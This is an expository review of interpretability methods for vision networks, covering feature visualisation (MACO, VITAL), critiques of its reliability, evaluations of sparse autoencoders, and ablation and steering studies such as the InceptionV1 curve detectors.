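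Their remedy, MACO, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. Each wave has a magnitude r, which sets its contrast, and a phase φ, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases, so the image always has the same amount of fine detail as an average photograph. This removes the need to choose λ. MACO also uses only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, instead of the older recipe's ten or so.

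Fel and colleagues tested images made for one network on six others. For images from a vision transformer, the six networks chose the intended category between 48% and 84% of the time, compared with 25% to 62% for images made with the Fourier method. On another transformer, removing the crops and the noise produced images that activated the unit more strongly but were less natural. The average category score rose from about 5 to 11.7, while the distance from real photographs on a standard measure grew from 208 to 324.5. Fel and colleagues also concede that a visualization may need an unnatural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature. This is a serious limitation because finding spurious features is one of the main reasons to look inside a classifier.

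The best constraint also depends on the starting point. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts with a photograph instead of noise and changes it to raise the activation. On Inception-V1, an older convolutional network, MACO gave slightly noisier images with less contrast in this setting, and the paper uses the Fourier method instead.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) synthesises an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising the feature's activation. The reference images are photographs of the category for an output unit, or strongly activating patches for a hidden one. For each channel, the method sorts the activations from all positions and compares the two sorted lists. If a channel's reference values at four positions are 0, 0, 1 and 5, an image with the same values in a different order matches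 perfectly. An image that repeats the pattern everywhere, with values 5, 5, 5 and 5, has a mean squared error of (25 + 25 + 16 + 0)/4 = 16.5. This discourages the repetition common in other visualisations.

For images generated from ResNet50, a convolutional network, CLIP named the right category for 67% of VITAL's, close to its 69% for real photographs. It was right for only 13% of MACO's images and 7% of the Fourier method's. ResNet50 recognised just 29% of the MACO images made to maximise its own category scores. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, in which other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO images from a related network. The networks and settings differ, and such scores seem to depend heavily on them.

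Because VITAL imitates real images, it can copy details that the unit ignores, such as the grass in photographs of dogs. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem for hidden units by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit, but they compute that relevance with an attribution method, so the image is only as trustworthy as that method.

### Do visualizations take the same path as photographs?

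If a visualization explains why photographs of cats activate a "cat" unit, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as the photographs do, such as those for fur or paws. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using visualizations made by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert for units in the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit's category is known.

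They chose ten categories at random and made ten visualizations for each. For every layer, they measured how similarly two images activate its units with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They then rescaled the result:

match = (v − d) / (s − d)

Here v is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same category, s is the average between two photographs of the same category, and d is the average between photographs of different categories. A match of 1 means a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of aeroplanes do. If s were 0.5, d 0.3 and v 0.32, the match would be (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

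The match was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that differences in edges and colours in the early layers would not matter much. But the middle layers include those that *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to patterns and parts of objects, and in those layers a good synthesised image of a cat should have something in common with real images of cats.

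Synthetic images may fail simply because they are unusual, as any unusual image would. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed s and d with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains no ImageNet categories. Photographs of the same category in these datasets still matched each other much better than visualizations matched photographs, except in the last few layers. But this control compares unfamiliar photographs with one another, not with ImageNet photographs, so they would still match well if the change of dataset shifted all their activations in the same way. The control makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that visualizations may be further from ordinary photographs than either dataset is.

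The check also covers only one network and one way of making visualisations, and it counts every unit in a layer, including any that the "cat" unit does not depend on. A visualisation could also pass the check and still mislead. For a unit that detects grass, a realistic image of a cow on grass may activate all the usual units while wrongly suggesting that the unit detects cows. Even so, the result undermines the claim that these visualisations show how the network processes photographs, though not the narrower claim that the synthesised pattern causes the activation.

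Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can change its visualizations while keeping its behaviour on natural images practically the same, so an outside auditor should not rely on the visualizations.

### What the extremes reveal about other values

Even a perfectly optimised visualisation shows only the input that activates a feature most, or the inputs that activate it most and least if the researcher also minimises the activation. This is not enough to predict how the feature responds to other inputs. For example, for x between 0 and 1, f(x) = x and f(x) = x²⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations would be identical. But at x = 0.9 the first gives 0.9 and the second about 0.12, so someone who knew only the extremes could not tell whether the value there was closer to the maximum or the minimum.

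Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. If you guess that a function's value is midway between its minimum and maximum, you will never be wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for general functions and for neural networks, no method of predicting the value from the extremes can guarantee a smaller error. Their proof uses two functions that agree at both ends. One stays at its minimum until halfway and then climbs to its maximum, while the other reaches its maximum by halfway and stays there. At the halfway point they differ by the whole range, so any guess is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. Both functions consist of straight pieces, so a network with enough units can compute either exactly.

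The table gives their results for functions about which something is already known.

| What is known about the function | Do the extremes allow prediction of other values? | Do they show which extreme a new value is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as its inputs rise | No | No |
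| It is convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl | No | No |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear, apart from a constant, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that there is no guarantee. For convex functions, the unavoidable error is a quarter of the range rather than half. The linear case is the most surprising. Suppose two units receive a picture with two pixels. One unit outputs the brightness of the left pixel, and the other outputs 1 minus the brightness of the right pixel. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. But if both pixels are white, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The case of a straight line with one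 input is of little practical use, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. The linear result does depend on the limits on pixel brightness. Geirhos and colleagues point out that without those limits, the best pattern for a linear function would be proportional to its weights, and that a suitable penalty could also make prediction possible. This is why the patterns of Erhan and colleagues are informative in the first layer.

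The theorem describes a worst case. For every unit that an observer predicts correctly, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the same prediction would be wrong. The theorem doesn't show how often training produces such units. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave their frequency as an open problem. The theorem is compatible with the finding that people predict better than chance which of two photographs activates a unit strongly when they can see its visualizations.

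There is also weak evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units of Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues ran gradient ascent from exemplars and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction during the first steps. People had interpreted units better when the gradient turned less (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path deviated from a straight line, showed no relation to interpretability (0.02). The researchers call the finding preliminary.

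They advise using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm what a feature does, and combining them with exemplars and other methods. Exemplars pass the path check automatically because they are photographs. But the theorem also extends to them, since two functions can share their ten highest points and differ at nearby points. Combining the methods can still correct a wrong first impression. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a unit whose visualization had eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. They synthesised further images to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and the images suggested that the unit detects the texture of fur. Its exemplars supported this, including a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

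## Splitting activations into sparse features

Exemplars and synthesised images can show what a direction responds to, but researchers still have to choose which directions to examine. Bau and colleagues found that random directions match labelled concepts poorly. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find more promising ones. It learns a large set of directions, often called a dictionary, and reproduces a layer's activations on any given image by adding a few of them together.

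### Three features in two units

The reason to expect such directions is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. When there are more directions than units, the directions can't all be at right angles, so features interfere with one another. But this interference is harmful only when features occur together, and most features are absent from most images.

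Suppose a layer has two units and represents dogs with the direction (1, 0), cars with (0, 1) and flowers with (0.6, 0.8). At strength 5, a dog gives the activations (5, 0), a car gives (0, 5) and a flower gives (3, 4). The first unit responds to dogs and flowers and the second to cars and flowers, so both are polysemantic, and neither responds only to flowers.

Small artificial networks learn to share units in this way. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated an experiment by Elhage and colleagues where a network must pass a list of made-up features through a narrower layer and recover them. With 40 features and 20 units, no features shared a dimension when all were always present. When each feature was absent 30% of the time, 74% of them shared one, and when each was absent 60% of the time, nearly all did. This shows that superposition can arise from ordinary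 training, but it doesn't show how much of the polysemanticity in an image classifier comes from superposition.

### Encoder, decoder and TopK rule

An SAE receives the list h of a layer's activations and computes

a = max(0, W_enc(h − b) + c)

z = TopK(a), which keeps the k largest values in a and sets the others to zero

ĥ = W_dec z + b

The first two lines are the encoder and the third is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of z is that feature's activation. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b and c to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small on average, while the vision network stays fixed.

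In the toy layer, let b and c be zero, let k be 1, and let the encoder use the same three directions as the decoder. For the flower picture, a = (3, 4, 5), in the order dog, car, flower. The rule keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the layer's activations exactly. The dog picture gives a = (5, 0, 3) and the car picture gives a = (0, 5, 4), so the largest value again belongs to the right feature. But a photograph with a dog of strength 3 and a car of strength 4 also produces the activations (3, 4), so the SAE reconstructs them perfectly using the flower feature instead of the dog and car features.

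Instead of using TopK, older SAEs add a penalty to the error, λ times the sum of the activations in z. This penalty makes every activation too small, and TopK was designed to avoid that side effect, as *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) explains. For the dog picture, the older SAE minimises (5 − z)² + λz, and with λ = 1 the best value of z is 4.5 instead of 5. With TopK, however, k is an arbitrary choice, and reconstruction gets worse if a researcher later uses a different k.

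### Whole images or patches

For a vision transformer, a researcher can train the SAE on one list of activations per image or one per patch. Image-level training usually takes the list from a special token that gathers information from all the patches. With patch-level training, a picture of 196 patches gives 196 lists, and each feature's activations map where in the picture it is active. Image-level training gives no such map, and it represents a picture of a dog on grass as a single list that mixes information about both. Patch-level training may separate the dog from the grass better, although attention still mixes some information between patches.

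Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained image-level SAEs on CLIP and found features whose most strongly activating images were all close-ups of koalas or all hockey scenes. They also used features from SAEs trained on image patches to steer what a language model wrote about pictures.

To compare features with units, they introduced the Monosemanticity Score. A second network, DINOv2, measures how similar each pair of images is. The feature's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by the product of the rescaled activations on its two images. Suppose a feature has a rescaled activation of 1 on each of two koala pictures and 0.2 on a picture of a ruler, and that the koala pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler picture.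 The three weights are 1, 0.2 and 0.2, and the score is (0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02)/1.4, or about 0.67.

In every CLIP layer tested, the best unit scored 0.01. The best feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the SAE had as many features as the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. In the last layer, about 90% of the features in an SAE of the same size as the layer scored higher than the units.

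Part of this gap may come from the rescaling. If a unit ranges from −1 to 1 and is near 0 for an ordinary picture, that picture's rescaled activation is about 0.5. Thousands of ordinary pictures therefore lower the unit's score, even if its exemplars are all koalas. A sparse feature is exactly 0 on most pictures, so those pictures have no weight in its score.

To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 strongest images for each of two features or units and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, each answered three times. The majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. This makes the score a reasonable measure of how alike the strongest images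 look. But a feature whose strongest images all show dogs on grass would score well whether it responds to the dogs or to the grass, and the participants did not see images that activated the features more weakly.

The images that activate a feature more weakly are varied. Jacquier and colleagues trained image-level SAEs with 8,192 features and found the ImageNet category that activated each feature most often. With k = 32 on CLIP, that category supplied on average only 22% of the images that activated the feature. A low figure isn't necessarily a fault, because a fur detector, for example, should respond to many categories.

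### Tests against annotated concepts

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that people have already given to images. In one dataset, the labels cover 312 attributes of birds, such as the pattern on the breast. In the other, they cover everyday objects. For each label, the method picks the feature whose activating images best match the images with that label. It then sets aside the images this feature accounts for and looks for another feature to cover the rest, choosing up to three features in all. Groups chosen this way matched the labels better than single features did, so an SAE often splits one human concept among several features.

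A feature may match an attribute only because it responds to something that often appears with that attribute. To test for this, the researchers also used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a solid or a spotted breast. When the breast changes from solid to spotted, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" features switch on 30 times and off 5 times, a net change of 0.25, while the "solid" features switch off 20 times and never on, a net change of −0.2. The score is the first net change minus the second, or 0.25 − (−0.2) = 0.45.

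Klotz and colleagues ran each measure on trained SAEs, on an untrained SAE with random weights, and on random activations. For CLIP, the matching score was clearly lower without training, and the score on edited pairs fell almost to zero. The Monosemanticity Score, averaged over all features, hardly changed. The trained features therefore carry information about these concepts that random ones lack, but the Monosemanticity Score detects this difference poorly.

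The same tests give evidence against using very large dictionaries. With TopK SAEs on the bird pictures, matching improved up to 2,048 features, while the score on edited pairs peaked early and then dropped sharply. On the bird attributes, every SAE also scored well below directions fitted to the labels, one per attribute. If a researcher already has labels for a concept, fitting a direction to them works better than searching an SAE, but an SAE can produce candidate features that nobody thought to label.

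### Explaining features automatically

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapt a score from language models that measures whether a description predicts a feature's activations. They train SAEs on patches from DINOv2, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and a standard vision transformer. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Divide each image into a grid of four by four and have a captioning model describe every square.
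2. Give a language model the captions and the feature's activations for five strongly activating images, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give the model this explanation with the captions of five other strongly activating images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activations.
4. Correlate the predictions with the true activations.

Shuffling the captions reduced the average score in one set-up from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry relevant information. In a user study, 16 people did the same task for two features, which responded to branches and to water. Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87, because there were so few images, and results for two easily named features are weak evidence about the thousands of others.

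The table shows the average for each type of SAE over the nine combinations of network and dataset, calculated from the published results. Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, subtracting what each explains before choosing the next.

| Type of SAE | Share of features active | Variance explained | Monosemanticity Score | Automatic-explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
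| TopK | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.008 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three types reconstruct the activations about equally well, but matching pursuit ranks last on one measure of interpretability and first on the other. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that, with three exceptions, the usual measures do not correlate with one another or with the automatic-explanation score. The exceptions are all between measures of how sparse the features are and how the dictionary's directions are arranged.

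The comparison correlates averages for 27 set-ups, so it can't show whether two measures agree about individual features. Two of the three types are barely sparse, with half or a fifth of their features active, whereas the SAEs of Jacquier and colleagues used as few as 32 out of 8,192.

The very low Monosemanticity Scores also need explaining, since Pach and colleagues found scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for comparable SAEs. Patch-level training may be one cause. Another may be that their printed formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. In the koala example, this gives 0.94/3, or 0.31, instead of 0.67, and a rarely active feature would score almost 0. The scores near 1 in their results seem to require dividing by the total weight. In the table, the score falls as features become rarer, as it would under the printed formula.

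### Random dictionaries

The most direct challenge to SAEs comes from research on language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They also trained versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. These versions should do much worse if the usual scores measure what an SAE has learned. The table gives results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma, with about 160 features active at a time. The classification score measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as the topic of a news story, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures how well the SAE can be used to change one fact in the model's output, such as a city's country, without changing others.

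| Version | Variance explained | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model used written descriptions of features to predict which texts would activate them. Its predictions were correct 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% of the time for the SAE whose feature directions were close to their random starting values.

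That version is not really random, though, because its directions could still be trained as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given target. A mixture of 0.8 of the start and 0.6 of the target obeys the limit and has a similarity of about 0.6 to the target, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The versions with completely fixed parts are a stricter control, and they do noticeably worse on reconstruction and editing. Their classification scores are still surprisingly close to the trained SAE's, probably because among 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

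Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions, while the fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones.

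In their only test on vision, they compared by eye, without scores, exemplars from trained and random SAEs on CLIP. Some trained features in two of the layers looked clearer than random ones, but many in the other two were ambiguous. The comparison by Klotz and colleagues, in which training made a clear difference, is stronger evidence for vision.

### Repeated runs and dominant features

Another difficulty is that two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, a finding by Paulo and Belrose (2025) that both Korznikov and colleagues and Chiaburu and colleagues cite. A result from Gemma suggests why. After 5% of training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its directions had hardly moved from their random start. If an SAE can reconstruct this much while staying near any random start, different starts will probably lead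 to different features. In the toy layer, a fourth feature would have nothing left to reconstruct, so one run might use it to split dogs by breed and another to split cars by colour.

This instability is more serious than the change in a network's units after retraining, because here the network stays the same and only the tool for describing it changes. Two different dictionaries can't both be the network's own list of features. Average scores don't reveal the problem, since the variance explained differed by only about 0.001 across three runs on Gemma. A feature that appears in only one run may still be a useful direction, but it needs evidence of its own.

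Averages can also hide polysemantic features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each feature's share of the total activation on an input across hundreds of language-model SAEs. The ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8%, and in some SAEs for more than 30%. The features with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. Suppose all but ten of a dictionary's 1,000 features have a single meaning. The dictionary is 99% monosemantic by count, but if those ten carry 30% of the activation on a typical input, the meaning of that 30% is unclear. Zhang and Wang suggest that patches of an image are less ambiguous than words, so the problem may be smaller in vision.

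### What sparsity and reconstruction can establish

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these results discredit the scores more than the features. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs, and their trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the random versions in all 30 comparisons. Better training may also help. Jacquier and colleagues penalized the activations that the TopK rule sets to zero, but only for features that the rule keeps on at least one other image in the same training step. On a supervised vision transformer with k = 32, this raised the average share of a feature's images that belong to its main category from 24% to 38% and left reconstruction practically unchanged.

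Another defence is that features may be meaningful in groups even if single ones are not. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by classifying concepts from five features at once, and the best random versions were only 3.0% to 7.9% behind. They add that most applications label or alter features one at a time, so success with groups would not justify those applications.

Good reconstruction shows that the features together preserve most of the variation in a layer, but it doesn't show that the remainder is unimportant. The CLIP SAEs of Pach and colleagues with k = 20 explained 66.8% of the variance, and the missing third could include something the network relies on. Sparsity keeps the description of each image short, which makes it easier to read.

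Neither property shows that the individual directions are the right ones. The toy layer's two units reconstruct every picture perfectly without an SAE, and only the preference for fewer active parts favours describing (3, 4) as "one flower" rather than "a dog and a car". The correct description depends on what later layers do with those activations, such as whether they raise the score for flowers, and SAE training doesn't take that into account.

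## Intervening on a feature to see whether the network uses it

A feature can carry information that no later layer uses. In the two-unit layer described earlier, the flower direction is (0.6, 0.8), so a flower of strength 5 gives the activations (3, 4). If a unit in the next layer weights these by 0.8 and −0.6, its input is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, and it would be 0 for a flower of any strength. If every unit in the next layer had weights in this proportion, the network's output could not depend on the flower direction, even though a researcher who recorded the layer would find it easily. Ordinary training does not penalise unused information, so it can remain.

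Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by ablating it, as with the invented dog unit, or by steering it. Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero or, in some cases, to its average. In steering, researchers set the activation to some other value, usually a high one, and check whether the output changes as the feature's label would lead them to expect.

### Selective units and important units

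It seems natural to assume that units which respond mainly to one category matter most to a classifier. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's mean activation for the category that activates it most, and r is its mean activation for all other categories. A unit with a mean of 4 for dogs and 1 for everything else has an index of 3/5 = 0.6. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all categories and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

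Morcos and colleagues set units to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted this rise (rank correlation 0.095), and many highly selective units barely affected the error. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to raise the error less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed none. In an ImageNet network, selective channels were also no more important than unselective ones.

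Accuracy averaged over all images can hide damage to one category. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing a single unit could reduce accuracy on particular categories while barely changing overall accuracy. The damage was more concentrated on a few categories than when they removed random directions.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They removed the 512 units of the last convolutional layer one at a time and, for each kind of scene, ranked the units by how much their removal harmed recognition on the training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on other images. For "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses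 and trees. With these four removed, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%.

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across categories. Removing each category's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

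The difference in measures explains part of the conflict with Morcos and colleagues. The test set has 100 images per scene, so even if the network missed every ski resort, its overall accuracy would drop by at most 100/36,500, or about 0.27 percentage points. This explanation is weaker for CIFAR-10, where each category makes up a tenth of the images. The two groups also selected units differently. Morcos and colleagues chose units by their selectivity for a category, whereas Bau and colleagues chose them by importance and then looked at their labels. A snow detector can help identify several kinds of scene, so it may have low class selectivity and still represent a clear concept. The units that mattered to the most categories matched labelled concepts best. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features of this kind.

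Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. The networks did not need class selectivity, and in some cases it made them worse.

### Removing trees and adding doors

In an image generator, the effect of an intervention is visible in the picture. Bau and colleagues took a generator trained on photographs of churches and identified the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. To test this match, they removed the units, which reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

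Bau and colleagues also steered the generator by forcing 20 door units to a high activation at a chosen position. If the position was on a building, the generator usually drew a door whose size and style suited the building, but it almost never drew one in the sky or on a tree. So the units contribute to doors, but their effect depends on the surrounding activations.

Ablation does not remove all objects equally well. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier paper from the same project, it made the tables and chairs in conference rooms smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. The paper suggests that a generator learns to treat objects as less optional when they define a scene. In another experiment, removing 20 units associated with visual flaws improved a standard score of image quality from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while removing 20 random units as a control left it at 43.17.

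### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The most thorough case for what a visual feature represents concerns ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue that each unit responds to curves at one orientation, and that together the units cover all orientations.

Cammarata and colleagues began with more than 800 natural images, drawn in equal numbers from every range of one unit's activation. Cammarata sorted them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images without a curve. Strong activations reliably meant curves, which is evidence that the unit is specific to curves. Weak activations are far more common, however, and many of those images had no curve that he noticed. When the team weighted each activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted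 for 55% of the total. Most images labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all, which is evidence against its sensitivity. The team attributes both problems partly to labelling errors, because tracing the activations back to the previous layer exposed faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

Cammarata and colleagues drew curves of controlled orientation and radius to test whether the unit was a clock detector, since many of the images that activated it most showed clocks. A simple arc at the right orientation could raise the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Angles activated the unit less, and its response grew as the corner became rounder. Changes of colour and brightness made little difference, and the unit responded across a wide range of radii. These results provide evidence that the unit is sensitive to curves, specific to them rather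 than to clocks or corners, and invariant to other changes in the image. The invariance is limited, however, as barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

A tuning curve plots a unit's activation against one property of the image. To make one for orientation, the researchers rotated photographs that activated a curve-detecting unit. As that unit's activation fell, the unit for the next orientation became more active. This shows that the units are sensitive to orientation, so each one represents a curve facing a particular way, not just any curve.

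The weights provide another kind of evidence. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the five-by-five grids of weights that connect simpler curve detectors to later ones. The positive weights form an arc. At each point along it, an earlier detector for a curve in a similar orientation excites the later unit, and detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. The same weights apply to every image, so this evidence isn't limited to a chosen set of images. It supports specificity, since Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights of a second, unrelated cause of activation. But they could not explain many of the smaller weights and don't rule out a rare second stimulus.

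Units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature in the next layer take input from the curve detectors, with the weights arranged as one would expect. This shows that later units receive the curve information and use it sensibly, but not how much any of the network's final answers depends on it.

Finally, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) sets the weights of a small network by hand, following this account of the algorithm. The network's units respond to drawn curves much as the learned ones do across a range of radii and orientations, so the account is sufficient to reproduce the measured sensitivity. To provide evidence that InceptionV1 uses these features, the handwritten units would have to replace the learned ones in InceptionV1 and preserve its answers.

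The network probably detects curves outside these ten units too. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found more curve detectors, partly in units that earlier researchers could not interpret. Removing the ten units would therefore leave some curve detection in place.

### Interventions on sparse features

SAEs raise a practical problem, because replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction can itself change the output. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back. They encode the activations x, record the error e = x − x̂, change one feature from z to z′, decode the result and add e. Everything else cancels, which leaves

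x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

where d is the feature's direction. If the activations are (3.2, 4.1) and the SAE describes them as a flower of strength 5.2, its reconstruction is (3.12, 4.16) and the error is (0.08, −0.06). Setting the flower to zero leaves exactly that error, and any change in the output comes from removing the flower.

Stevens and colleagues report that changing features for bird markings altered the predicted species in the expected way. In a network that labels every region of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" and leave the rest intact.

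Broader surveys suggest that most features don't have such clear effects. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set one feature at a time to a high value on every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. A feature that moves all the probability evenly onto n words scores 1/n. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 passed a threshold of 0.1, which corresponds to ten words. About 100 of these moved all the probability to one concept. One of the strong features was for dragons. Many of those that fell short of the threshold had little effect or spread the probability over hundreds of words.

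Joseph and colleagues found that steering a quarter of the SAE's features reached about 550 words, while steering a quarter of the layer's units reached about 50. The share that can be steered is similar for both, at 10% to 15%, so the SAE's advantage seems to come mainly from having many more features than the layer has units.

A feature can have a clear label and still have little effect on the network's predictions. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a classifier to recognise 70 families of aircraft and chose eight SAE features with recognisable themes, such as cockpits or cabin windows. Setting each feature to zero at every position, for its 50 strongest patches, changed none of the predictions. The correct family's score fell by only 0.098 on average, though zeroing random features had almost no effect.

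For one of the eight features, all 50 patches came from Boeing 737s and most showed the rear landing gear. Removing the feature lowered the score for the correct class by 0.073, while blurring the surrounding part of the picture lowered it by 4.303. The region mattered, but blurring it affects many features at once, and this feature contributed only a small part of the evidence. Sharma studied a single network and picked the features by hand, so the result shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

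### Unnatural states and hidden backups

An intervention may create activations that never occur in ordinary use. Suppose a unit is 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest. Its average is 1, a value it never takes, so setting it to its average may disrupt later layers more than setting it to zero. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that using averages did more damage than using zeros. Steering carries the same risk. Joseph and colleagues raised features as high as 150, and they note that some of the diffuse effects may come from pushing activations too far from normal.

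Comparing with random units or features and measuring side effects both help. In artificial networks whose true features are known, Bal divides the drop in the target feature's output after ablation by the average change in the other features' outputs. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation affected the target no more than the other features. Bal also shows that a mistake can look like a lack of effect. One learned direction pointed opposite to the true feature, so increasing it pushed the output below zero. The network sets negative outputs to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0. Control is imperfect even when the direction is right. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports that steering a vision feature usually moves the monitored response the intended way, but not always, and not always steadily as the strength increases.

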